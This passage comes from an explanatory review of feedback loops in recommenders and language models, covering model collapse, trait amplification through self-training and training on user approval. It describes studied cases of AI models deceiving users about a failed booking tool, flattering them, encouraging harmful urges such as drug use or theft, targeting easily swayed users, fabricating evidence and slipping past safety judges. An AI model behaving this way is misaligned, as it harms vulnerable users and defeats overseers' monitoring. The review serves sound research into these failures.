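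Among the defenses that didn't require knowing which items were part of the campaign, a penalty for synchronized activity worked best and helped in all six combinations of dataset and ranking method. Making lists more diverse was slightly counterproductive on average, because it could push down competing items without lowering the scores of the campaign's items. But the simulation detects synchronized activity without error, while a real platform would sometimes mistake a fan club or a protest movement for a manipulation campaign.

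### Whether remedies keep working

Mansoury and colleagues predicted in 2020 that a remedy for popularity bias would also slow its growth, because each round would pass less bias on to the next. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, tested two remedies over 50 rounds. Both reorder a finished list of recommendations. xQuAD moves less popular items up, and Calibration matches the list's mix of popular and obscure items to the user's history. In each round, every user picked one of 30 recommended items at random and usually gave it a high rating.

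The researchers also provide a baseline for popularity. In the data from Epinions, a product review site, 8,485 users each add one rating per round to a catalog of 8,462 items, so random recommendations would raise the average item's rating count by about 1 per round. The recommended items' popularity rose much faster, so the extra ratings alone can't explain the increase.

On the larger of two MovieLens datasets, both remedies reduced popularity bias throughout the simulation, but only at high settings (0.6 or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1). On the Epinions data, they often had little effect. Holzleitner and colleagues attribute this to sparse data, since the average Epinions user has 35 ratings and the average MovieLens user has 96. But their design also makes the loop stronger for Epinions. After 50 rounds, simulated ratings make up about 59% of the Epinions data and 34% of the MovieLens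 data, so the remedies had more to counteract there. The remedies stayed on in every round, so the results show that they can keep working while in use, but not what would happen if a company switched them off.

The choice of recommender can matter as much as the remedy. NeuMF, which had preserved collective diversity in the 2025 shopping simulation, again covered much more of the catalog than most of the other algorithms. But its accuracy was only average this time, so a company can't count on an algorithm with wide coverage to be highly accurate too.

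Holzleitner and colleagues cite a simulation of sites that recommend people to connect with, such as LinkedIn. Fairness measures improved the overall figures, but the minority groups they were meant to help remained at a disadvantage in the long run.

The 2025 review by Stoecker and colleagues shows that researchers rarely check for this. Of the 24 studies that tested a remedy through repeated updates, 17 changed how the model trains and only three, like Holzleitner's, adjusted its finished output. Thirteen measured only performance, such as accuracy or clicks, four measured only fairness, and seven measured both. Seven of the 24 tested their remedies only on live users. Six of these measured only performance, so they can't show whether the bias came back.

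## Experiments that train a language model on its own output

The simulations described so far all had users, even if those users only accepted what they were given. In a simpler kind of experiment without users, a language model writes text, researchers train the next model on that text, and the cycle repeats. The results depend heavily on whether each round's text replaces the older data or is added to it, and on whether training restarts from the same fixed model each round or continues from the latest one.

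### Model collapse and the replies to it

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) described model collapse, a process in which models that learn from earlier models' output gradually lose information about the original data. Rare content disappears first. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and a model that has learned this proportion perfectly writes 1,000 texts. There is about a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case the next model can't learn about it from them. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a small model on Wikipedia articles and then, over several rounds, on its own continuations of them. The model got worse over the rounds, but only slightly when the researchers kept 10% of the original data.

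Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't have to throw the old data away. They trained small models on children's stories. Error rose when each round's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories joined the old. Their proof for a simpler type of model shows why. With replacement, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, the *n*th round adds error in proportion to 1/*n*², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64. Larger amounts of purely generated text only slowed the damage, so volume alone was not enough. (The "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows the value of keeping a fixed reference, not of human writing as such.)

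The dispute is partly about what "collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the catastrophic predictions unrealistic, since those predictions mostly assume that developers delete all their old data, but take the loss of rare cases seriously.

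More recent papers examine how much outside data a model needs, and what kind. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that models need more human data than earlier work implied, and that a small fixed share is not enough. Hardt's more optimistic result assumes unlimited data, which rules out the sampling error that causes the rare disease to be lost. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that train on one another's output. In these networks, a model can learn entirely from generated text without collapsing if the text comes from a model with stable sources of its own. *ForTIFAI* (2025) changes the training method to exclude words the model already predicts with high confidence. Models trained this way tolerated over 2.3 times as much generated data before collapsing.

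Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two seven-billion-parameter models on their own output for ten rounds, restarting from the same base model each round. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This score rose to 0.47 by the third round and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so a three-round study would have reported an improvement. Discarding the 30% of the text that a larger model rated worst each round prevented the decline, but discarding a random 30% did not.

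### Seven planted traits

Collapse is a general decline. A company that retrains its chat assistant may worry more about one particular tendency, such as flattery, getting stronger while everything else still works. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this directly. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.)

The researchers first trained a model on a small set of examples showing one of seven traits: sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), mystical effusiveness ("bliss"), pessimism about NVIDIA shares, or "misalignment", for which the examples were risky financial advice. In one sycophancy example, a user decides to replace all her books with rocks, and the model calls it a genius move. This seeded model then generated the training data for the next model, and the process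 repeated.

In each round, GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. If *s*ⱼ is the trait score after round *j* and *s*₀ is the seeded model's score, a run counts as amplification when

*s*ⱼ − *s*₀ ≥ 15 for at least one round *j* ≥ 4

The threshold filters out most scoring noise. However, a seeded model that already scores above 85 can never count as showing amplification, and a slow rise of ten points would not count either.

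The researchers used three training methods. In chat training, the new model imitates its predecessor's answers to requests for advice. In document training, it imitates free-form documents, which is closer to learning from web pages. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to the same question.

| Method | Traits tested | Restarting from the original model | Continuing from the latest model |
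|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | All seven | Occasional amplification, sensitive to small changes | Tested for hopelessness, with much the same results |
| Documents | Bliss, misalignment, NVIDIA | 12 of 270 runs amplified | No amplification in a test on one small model |
| Preferences | Lucky, bliss, misalignment, misanthropy | Almost no amplification | Strong for lucky and bliss, moderate for misanthropy, minimal for misalignment |

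Under the first two methods, traits mostly faded or stayed where they were. In one set of chat runs, bliss lasted 20 rounds without growing. Where a trait did grow, small changes in the settings could reverse the result. The lucky trait grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 generated answers per round, but with 26 seed examples it fell to almost nothing by the sixth round. In document training, the clearest cases of growth in bliss and misalignment appeared with 30 generated documents per round and vanished with 50. The rate of 12 in 270, about 4%, applies to the settings the researchers chose to try and is not the probability that a real product would amplify a trait.

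Roe and colleagues also reran chat settings that had produced amplification. With the same seeded model and new random choices afterwards, 43 of 170 runs amplified again, compared with only one of 170 when the seeded model was newly trained. They conclude that amplification is brittle. That is fair for most traits, but hopelessness amplified again in 60% of its reruns and accounts for 36 of the 43 repeat amplifications. The one-in-170 figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because two additional seed examples could turn a barely hopeless model into a strongly hopeless one, so many of the newly seeded models probably never acquired the trait and had nothing to amplify.

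### Why preference training is the exception

In the preference runs, the latest model's answers always counted as better and the original model's as worse. Roe and colleagues intended this as a simplified version of a product whose users keep preferring the newest release. When each round continued from the latest model, the lucky and bliss scores rose across a wide range of settings, in some runs nearly to the maximum.

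A model trained to imitate its predecessor can at best match it, and usually falls short because copying is imperfect. Preference training instead pushes the model toward the newer answers and away from the older ones, which can carry it past its predecessor. A penalty limits how far the model can move in each round, but only relative to where that round began. Suppose the penalty allows a trait score to rise by 10 points per round. A model that continues from the latest version can gain a total of 10, then 20, then 30 points, while one that restarts from the original each round can never gain more than 10. This fits the result that restarting mostly stopped the growth. Scores rose in only one restarted setup, which used a large dataset and a learning rate that never decreased, and even there they stopped rising after the second round.

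Continuing training from the latest model was not enough to make the trait grow without the preferences, as the document test shows. The trait still grew when the rejected answers came not from the original model but from the version just before the one that gave the preferred answers, because training on even a slight difference between two successive versions pushes the next one further in the same direction.

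These runs used a single four-billion-parameter model and a rule designed to favor the trait. They show what happens when approval consistently favors a trait, but they don't test whether real users' ratings do so. The preference runs also began with trait scores close to the original model's, so their scores had more room to rise than those in chat or document runs where seeding had already raised the score.

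### What the loss of coherence implies

Most amplified models became useless in other ways. The luckiest chat model answered almost entirely in emojis. Hopeless models repeated apologies, and some just echoed the question. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural safeguard, because nobody would want to release such a model.

This protection can fail in two ways. In the continued preference runs, the coherence score often stayed high while the average sentence got much shorter, so a developer who watched only that score could miss the change. The appendix to the study also reports that sycophantic chat models stayed fluent on the surface while they praised users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. Flattery can therefore become dangerous while the text remains coherent, and it is the trait that users are most likely to reward. Roe and colleagues advise developers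 to limit the number of preference rounds that build on one another and to track traits that raters tend to like.

### Bias that did grow

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, had reported a different pattern in GPT-2, a model from 2019. They trained it on 1,518 US news articles, split equally among left-leaning, center and right-leaning outlets. The model then generated a version of every article by continuing the headline and each block of the real text, and they trained the next model on the results. A classifier judged 46.8% of GPT-2's articles right-leaning before this training, 53.7% after training on the balanced real news, and 67.6% after six rounds of training on generated text. Center-leaning articles stayed at about 35%, so left-leaning ones almost disappeared.

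Even the model trained only on real news produced poor text. One of its samples repeats the same sentence about Donald Trump's position several times. The classifier labeled this sample centrist with over 99% confidence, although the researchers saw a shift to the right in it. Since the classifier was trained on human journalism, some of the measured drift may come from applying it to such repetitive text.

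Keeping 10% of the real articles in each round reduced the right-leaning share to 41.9% by the tenth round. A second experiment used the same safeguard but began with only center-leaning articles, and the center-leaning share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. The retained articles were also all center-leaning, so the model was moving closer to its real data, and the increase doesn't show that the safeguard failed. It does show that retaining real data preserves any slant in that data. The published version, *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), adds a statistical simulation in which bias grows without any sampling error, so preventing collapse does not necessarily prevent bias.

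In a newer study, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from 2024, on 27,752 short biographies and then on biographies it had partly written itself. For each of 28 professions, they compared how often the model recognized the profession of men and of women, squared the difference, and averaged the results. This gap was 13.2 at the start. After five rounds in which the model completed the openings of real biographies, the gap was 19.4 when training continued from the latest model and 17.9 when it restarted. With human text alone, the gap stayed between about 11 and 13.

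The gap reached those figures in different ways. With restarts, it jumped to 17.5 in the first round and then fluctuated, falling as low as 14.2. That looks more like one early increase that persisted than growth from round to round. With continued training, the gap rose more steadily, but the model's score on a general knowledge test also fell from 42% to 32%. In another continued run, where the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and then returned to 13.5. This was hardly a recovery, because by then the knowledge score was below 25%, the level of random guessing.

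### What could explain the difference

| | Wang and colleagues | Proskurina and colleagues | Roe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen3 and Llama 3, 1 to 70 billion |
| Data per round | 1,518 articles | 27,752 biographies | Often 30 to 1,000 examples |
| Tendency | Already in the model | Already in the model | Planted by the researchers |
| Choice of words | Deterministic | Random | Random |
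| Measure | Political classifier | Recognition of professions | Score from a language model |

Model size could matter, because small models lose quality quickly. Data volume is a weaker explanation, because the two studies that found growing bias used more data than most of Roe and colleagues' runs, and in those runs more data made traits steadier.

The way the model chose its words probably contributed to the GPT-2 result. A deterministic model can turn a slight bias in its predictions into a strong bias in its text, like the model in Taori and Hashimoto's example that always chooses "nurse". But the biographies show that bias can grow with random sampling too.

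Whether a tendency grows may depend most on where it came from. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies a theory of how languages change as one generation teaches the next. Under its assumptions, each learner fills gaps in the data with its own prior expectations, so a long chain of learners drifts toward those expectations. A gender stereotype from a model's original training would then grow in every round, even if each round restarts from the original model, because that model already has the stereotype. A planted belief about luck would fade because the original model doesn't have it. Hopelessness doesn't fit this account, since the original models showed almost none of it, yet it still amplified more often than the other traits in the reruns. Researchers could test the idea by tracking a planted trait and an existing bias in the same model,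 with the same data and sampling.

### The missing users

None of these experiments includes people. On the web, users decide which generated text to post, and they correct some of it first. Guo and colleagues approximate that selection with a quality filter, but the filter applies the same criteria in every round. Roe and colleagues acknowledge that people might stop preferring a model once its optimism or flattery became extreme, but their preference rule always rewards the newest answers. Users may instead come to share the model's views, as they do in the lock-in theorem.

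## Experiments that train a language model on users' approval

A company can train the next version of a chat assistant on users' reactions to its answers, such as a thumbs up, a heart or a complaint. These data are free to collect and come from the customers the company wants to keep. But approval is a poor measure of whether an answer helped. Users usually react before they have followed the advice. They see only part of what the system did, so a false "your table is booked" message looks the same as a true one. Many people also like answers that agree with them. OpenAI partly blamed short-term feedback for a flattering GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025.

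### Four simulated services

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an influential early experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training. In each round, the model held thousands of conversations with a second language model, which played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, then trained the model toward the first group and away from the second. They repeated this with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

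The conversations took place in four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations in all:

| Setting | The user's situation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to give in to a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | Encouragement | To encourage the urge, sometimes with practical tips |
| Bookings | Wants a ticket, room or table, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | Not mentioning the failure | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
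| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Getting the user to try it, because users who did had a good experience | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit considers selling medicine from her pharmacy to buy lottery tickets. The trained model calls the plan clever and tells her, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings."

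The original model rarely behaved like this outside the advice and politics settings, but harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training. They arose from random variation in the model's replies, without any special search method, and training on the ratings reinforced them. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in similar ways.

### Singling out a few users

In those runs, every user rewarded bad answers. That is unrealistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into easily swayed users, who approved of encouragement, and independent users, who approved of honest advice. The model received notes about each user, as an assistant with a memory function might, describing traits such as depending too much on the chatbot's advice.

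Even when only 2% of users were easily swayed, the model learned to identify them and encouraged their harmful urges about as often as when the group was much larger. It responded appropriately to the other 98%. An engineer who read 100 random conversations would expect to find only two with easily swayed users.

The notes made the two groups easy to tell apart, so the researchers also tried other clues, with equal numbers of both kinds of user. When the only clue was whether a user liked red or blue things, the model learned even faster, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. Without notes and with nearly identical opening messages, the model struggled when it had only one reply but succeeded in two-turn conversations. When the opening messages were identical, it had to rely on how the user responded. It then gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with easily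 swayed users and in 20% of those with independent users, who did not reward such replies.

The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it answered, which it had not done in training. In this reasoning, the model nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully from taking methamphetamine. The model still recommended the drug, on the grounds that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches an answer, but a monitor that searched these texts for admissions of bad intent would have found few.

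### Safety training, filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety examples into every round. This helped only a little, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

They then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. The filters often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting, and the reasons they failed varied between settings.

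In the therapy and politics settings, the judge flagged most of the harmful conversations, but the model learned the behavior anyway. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, the researchers suggest that the model extrapolated from the conversations that passed the filter, where slightly worse advice still got better ratings than good advice. By the end of training, the judge was rejecting almost every therapy conversation. Small differences between successive versions had a similar effect in Roe and colleagues' preference runs. A company therefore can't rely on removing the worst examples from its training data. It could also use the same judge to block replies in the finished product, which would have stopped most of the harm in these two settings.

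In the booking setting, the judge caught the lies, and the model switched to a tactic that the judge missed. When a user wanted tickets for an international film festival, the model replied that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter one. The user then had no reason to ask about the failed booking. The judge missed this even though the researchers had given it full access to the tool's error messages and told it that hiding them was deceptive. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll compared the process to whack-a-mole, because removing one tactic leaves the incentive for the next one in place.

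The developer would not have caught the problem with standard tests either. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Scores changed little even for models trained only on easily swayed users, and models trained with 2% of such users showed no difference from the original model. The added safety examples improved the scores, but the harmful therapy advice continued. The tests probably missed the behavior because their questions contain none of the clues that set it off. In a reply below the blog post, one of the researchers guessed that adding those clues to the questions would reveal much more sycophancy. Any company whose assistant keeps notes on its users could easily run this check.

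### How choosing answers becomes a reward

Users can also influence the next model without rating anything, through the answers they keep. The proof by Corrêa and colleagues that this selection acts as a reward of 1 or 0 compares two training methods. Let π(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the model gives answer *y* to request *x*. The symbol ∇log π(*y*|*x*) stands for the change in the model's parameters that would make this answer more likely. REINFORCE, a basic method of reinforcement learning, collects *N* answers, gives each a reward *R*, and changes the model by

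(1/*N*) × the sum of *R* × ∇log π(*y*|*x*) over all answers

If *R* is 0 for a rejected answer, that answer drops out of the sum. If *R* is 1 for a kept answer, the answer enters the sum unchanged. What remains is

(1/*N*) × the sum of ∇log π(*y*|*x*) over the kept answers

If there are *N*₊ kept answers, fine-tuning on them changes the model by

(1/*N*₊) × the sum of ∇log π(*y*|*x*) over the kept answers

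The two sums are identical, so the changes point in the same direction and differ only in size, by a factor of *N*₊/*N*. If users keep 50 of 1,000 answers, the reinforcement learning step is 5% as large as the fine-tuning step, but engineers set the step size separately.

This simple version covers only answers from the current model. Web data also contain answers from older models, and Corrêa and colleagues show that these count as if they carried a different reward. If a share *q* of the kept answers comes from an older model, the reward is proportional to

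(1 − *q*) + *q* × (older model's probability of the answer ÷ current model's probability)

If half of the data are old, an answer that both models are equally likely to give has a reward of 1, and one that the older model was four times as likely as the new model to give has a reward of 2.5. Training on old data therefore makes the new model more likely to give answers that had become less common, as long as users once approved of them.

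For the planning experiment, the researchers used Qwen3 4B and 1,000 puzzles of each type. When several solutions to the same puzzle were correct, they kept the shortest.

| Puzzle | Solved by original model | Solved after five rounds | Solved in all three runs, original model | Solved in all three runs, after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 52 | 154 | 5 | 38 |
| Planning for Mars rovers | 41 | 206 | 1 | 105 |
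| Pushing boxes (Sokoban) | 33 | 97 | 9 | 60 |

The later models also found longer solutions. For the blocks, most of the original model's plans had at most 20 steps, while the model from the fifth update found many plans with up to 35 steps.

The researchers tested each model on the same puzzles that supplied its training data, so it could have memorized some answers. But the last model for the block puzzles was trained on solutions to 356 of them and solved only about 154, which suggests that it wasn't simply repeating memorized solutions. Selecting which answers to train on clearly mattered, because when the researchers used every answer, right or wrong, the model solved about 79 block puzzles after five rounds, despite having over ten times as much data.

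According to the main text, each round continued from the latest model, but according to the appendix, each round restarted from the original model, using the solutions collected so far. If the appendix is right, the improvement passed from one round to the next entirely through the data. A company that retrains from a fixed starting model would then still be exposed to the effects of its users' choices.

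Unlike a program that rewards correct puzzle solutions, users who keep an answer may be rewarding its accuracy, its friendly tone or its agreement with them, and the developer has no written rule to inspect. Corrêa and colleagues warn that this unwritten reward could conflict with the rewards used in safety training. For example, if users tend to discard refusals, fine-tuning on the answers they keep would unintentionally weaken the model's tendency to refuse.

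### When approval increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a reward increases agreement with users' false beliefs. Their basic model describes preference training with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the ideal case, this training multiplies the probability of each answer by

*e*^(training strength × reward)

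and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Agreement increases exactly when agreeing answers have a larger average multiplier than answers that correct the user. When training is weak, it is enough to compare the average rewards. When training is strong, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can tip the balance, even if agreeing answers do worse on average.

For example, suppose a model endorses a user's false belief in 1% of its answers, and approval makes the multiplier for these answers *e* (about 2.7) times as large as for corrections. One round of training raises the share to 2.7%. If each round continues from the latest model and users' preferences stay the same, the share rises to 7%, 17%, 36% and 60% after the second to fifth rounds. If each round restarts from the original model with the same reward, the share stays at 2.7%. This compounding across rounds may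 help explain how rare replies became common so quickly in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. In this idealized calculation, a behavior with a probability of exactly zero can never become more common, but few behaviors of a language model are that unlikely.

Developers usually learn rewards from human comparisons, and Shapira and colleagues trace the unequal rewards to bias in those comparisons. Rewards that favored agreement were common in their computational tests. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. This changes the trained model as little as possible but requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

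### Follow-ups on newer models

Later experiments used different tasks and forms of approval. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a simulated audience of 20 people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, compared pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the version in each pair that most of the audience preferred, which amounted to a reward of 1 for that version and 0 for the other. A second method also trained the models to predict the audience's comments.

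Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, by widely varying amounts, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. With the second method, the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. The summary reports this as a 14% increase, but it amounts to about three more pitches in a test of 1,024. The summary also pairs that 14% with a 6.3% gain in sales from the other training method, where misleading pitches rose by only 5.7%.

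El and Zou also tested whether real people shared the simulated audience's preferences. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama model's pitch 56.2% of the time. This shows that what simulated customers approve of can also appeal to real people, but it does not show that people liked the misleading pitches in particular.

A small group of users can also affect a model's general honesty. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations with ordinary and biased users and trained the assistant on the results. Having 10% biased users was enough to make the assistant less honest on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

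Another experiment in the same paper shows why such thresholds need care. Hu and colleagues mixed bad medical advice into ordinary training data. Qwen2.5-7B became more deceptive fairly steadily as the share of bad advice grew, but Llama-3.1-8B's deception rate fell, rose and fell again, from 25.7% with no bad advice to 21.1% at a 5% share, 30.6% at 30% and 26.7% at 50%.

The largest increase in fabrication comes from an experiment that rewarded persuasion instead of approval. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models play the prosecutor in trials based on historical London criminal records. The models' reward was the change in a simulated juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. Because the prosecutor had to argue from a fixed list of evidence, the researchers could count invented claims. The number of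 invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six after 100 training steps when the juror initially leaned toward acquittal.

Some honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward did not favor them over dishonest ones. The trained models also became worse at recognizing their own fabrications when asked directly, so not all of the false claims were deliberate deception. Training a model to spot fabrications did not reliably make it more honest. The best results came from combining instructions on acceptable methods, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonest methods. These results are more encouraging than those of Williams and colleagues, but a fabrication that can be checked against courtroom evidence is much easier to detect than a gentle nudge away from booking a ticket.

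These three studies extend the 2024 experiment rather than replicate it, because none of them repeats its four original settings and all used fairly small open models.

### Were the users built to be fooled?

Williams and colleagues wrote the prompts that made their simulated users reward bad answers, so it is not surprising that a model trained on those rewards gave bad answers. In the simulations, the booking tool never worked, and users who took up smoking were glad they had. The researchers concede that these features are unrealistic, but reply that they wanted to know whether manipulation can emerge, not how common it would be, and that only a small share of real users would have to behave like the simulated ones. Some people do reward validation, and some might reward harmful replies on purpose. In their blog post, they add that the number of such users matters more than their share,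 just as a model can learn about Paris without 5% of its training data being about Paris.

This argument is convincing for bookings, because anyone can be fooled by an error they can't see. For therapy, its strength depends on how well the model can identify the users it can sway, and more data may not solve that problem. If a harmful response gains as much approval from an easily swayed user as it loses from an independent one, it raises expected approval only when the user is more likely than not to be easily swayed. When half of all users are easily swayed, any clue that is more common among them than among other users is enough, but when only 2% are, the clue has to be more than 49 times as common.

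The notes in the 2% test described the users' traits outright, while the tests with vaguer clues used groups of equal size. The experiments therefore don't show that a model can use vague clues to identify a group that makes up only 2% of users. It might be able to with a long chat history, because clues add up. Two independent clues that are each seven times as common among easily swayed users would together just reach the threshold.

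Williams and colleagues did not test real users, which they say would have been expensive and ethically difficult. Meta has since trained on real approval in a live product. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart reactions that people gave to answers from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart. The researchers trained a program to predict hearts, then used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared two versions with a baseline that ignored hearts:

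| | Baseline | Moderate weight on hearts | High weight on hearts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes arose because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the high weight sometimes said goodbye in every reply, whatever the user wrote. The program that predicted hearts also gave low scores to some justified refusals, which is the kind of conflict with safety training that Corrêa and colleagues warn about.

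Approval from real users can therefore reward the wrong behavior, even when nobody designs the users to be exploitable. But a cheerful goodbye is much less harmful than encouraging drug use, and Han and colleagues didn't break down their results by how vulnerable the users were. They did break them down by type of conversation, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may be most inclined to rely on a chatbot's approval. The live test compared versions trained on past reactions, so it can't show what would happen if Meta kept retraining on the hearts that each new version received.

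## Simulations of whole populations of users and models

In the experiments on approval, one model learned from users whose opinions stayed fixed and who couldn't switch to another product. An agent-based model simulates many individual users or models that follow stated rules and affect one another, so users can change their beliefs or switch models as the models change.

Simulations like these are much older than language models. In the DeGroot model, people repeatedly average their neighbors' opinions until everyone agrees. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, they stay partly attached to their first opinion, so disagreement lasts. In both models, the rule for updating opinions largely decides the outcome, which is a reason to be cautious about the two simulations below. One ends with everybody holding nearly the same belief, and the other can end with political groups relying on increasingly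 different models.

### A hundred people and one adviser

Qiu and colleagues followed their lock-in theorem with a simulation in which people state their beliefs in words. GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people and the adviser they all consulted. The four topics came from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView and included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring. In each of 200 rounds, the adviser read the group's beliefs and replied with its own. Each person then restated their view in fewer than ten words. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored every statement on a scale from 0 to 1 between two opposing stances.

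Diversity of belief fell on all four topics, and the groups ended near 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, people began in two camps with an average near 0.5 and finished close together at about 0.9. Some changed sides completely. On population decline, for example, some went from warning about a shrinking workforce to saying a well-managed decline would benefit the young. Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern in eight runs.

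The instructions account for much of this. They told each person that the adviser had expertise in the topic and assigned a level of trust, such as "moderately high". They also forbade people to call the issue complex and required an unambiguous stance, which discourages middle-of-the-scale answers. The adviser had to choose among beliefs already present in the group, so a view that died out was unlikely to return. Nobody met new evidence or talked to anyone else. The "extreme" ends of the scale could also be fairly mild. One end of the Ginsburg scale was the view that staying was a personal choice that doesn't diminish her legacy.

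The adviser was not retrained and learned only from the beliefs in its prompt. The simulation therefore models an adviser that repeatedly receives its own advice back, but not full deployment cycles.

The same language model also played every role, and it may be biased toward certain opinions. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) cites evidence that models drift back toward their own biases after being told to argue for a perspective. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026), agents played by Llama moved from extreme opinions toward agreement with the statement under discussion, while agents played by Gemma stayed split about evenly between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" for 100 rounds. If GPT-4.1-Nano is biased toward one answer about Ginsburg, 200 requests to reconsider might lead to that answer without any feedback loop. Qiu and colleagues could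 check this with an experimental arm in which the adviser can't see the group's beliefs, but they don't report one.

Their appendix shows that lock-in can depend on how a simulation is designed. In an earlier version, simulated users added facts to a shared list after talking to a tutor, and the tutor read the list. In two of three runs, the whole list collapsed into one topic, research integrity in one run and the thalamus in the other. The program kept only the top 100 items, however, and the lock-in disappeared when the researchers removed that limit. They discarded the design and modeled the new one on their theorem, so the final simulation illustrates the theorem in ordinary language but is a weak independent test of it.

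Real people's opinions may also converge less than those of AI agents. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) compared networks of humans, AI agents, and a mix of both. In its preliminary results, the human network kept the most varied opinions, and the mixed network seemed to converge faster.

### Which model people choose

In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) study what might happen when users can leave one model for another, which they can't do when there is only one adviser. They propose a "centrifugal alignment spiral" with three steps: people with different politics choose different models, each model learns from its own users and moves toward them, and the new differences between models affect who chooses which model next.

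The evidence for the first link comes from a companion experiment with 1,884 Americans. Participants rated answers from four AI systems and then picked one to help them with a task that paid for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok, and Democrats were more likely to pick Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in an initial task and 19.9 points in a later one that paid for accuracy. Across the experiment, 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred before.

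Törnberg and colleagues' loyalty estimates correspond to repeat rates of about 77% for participants who saw brand names and 65% for those who saw neutral labels. People were therefore responding partly to reputation, which matters for the third link.

### What partisan feedback does to a model

For the second link, the researchers made two copies of a language model and gave them feedback from opposite audiences. They took the 500 questions from Pew Research Center surveys on which Democrats and Republicans differed most, and had the model write eight answers to each. Fifty simulated users per question each marked a best and a worst answer. For one copy, 90% of these users were Democrats and 10% were Republicans, and for the other the shares were reversed. Preference training moved each copy toward the answers its audience liked.

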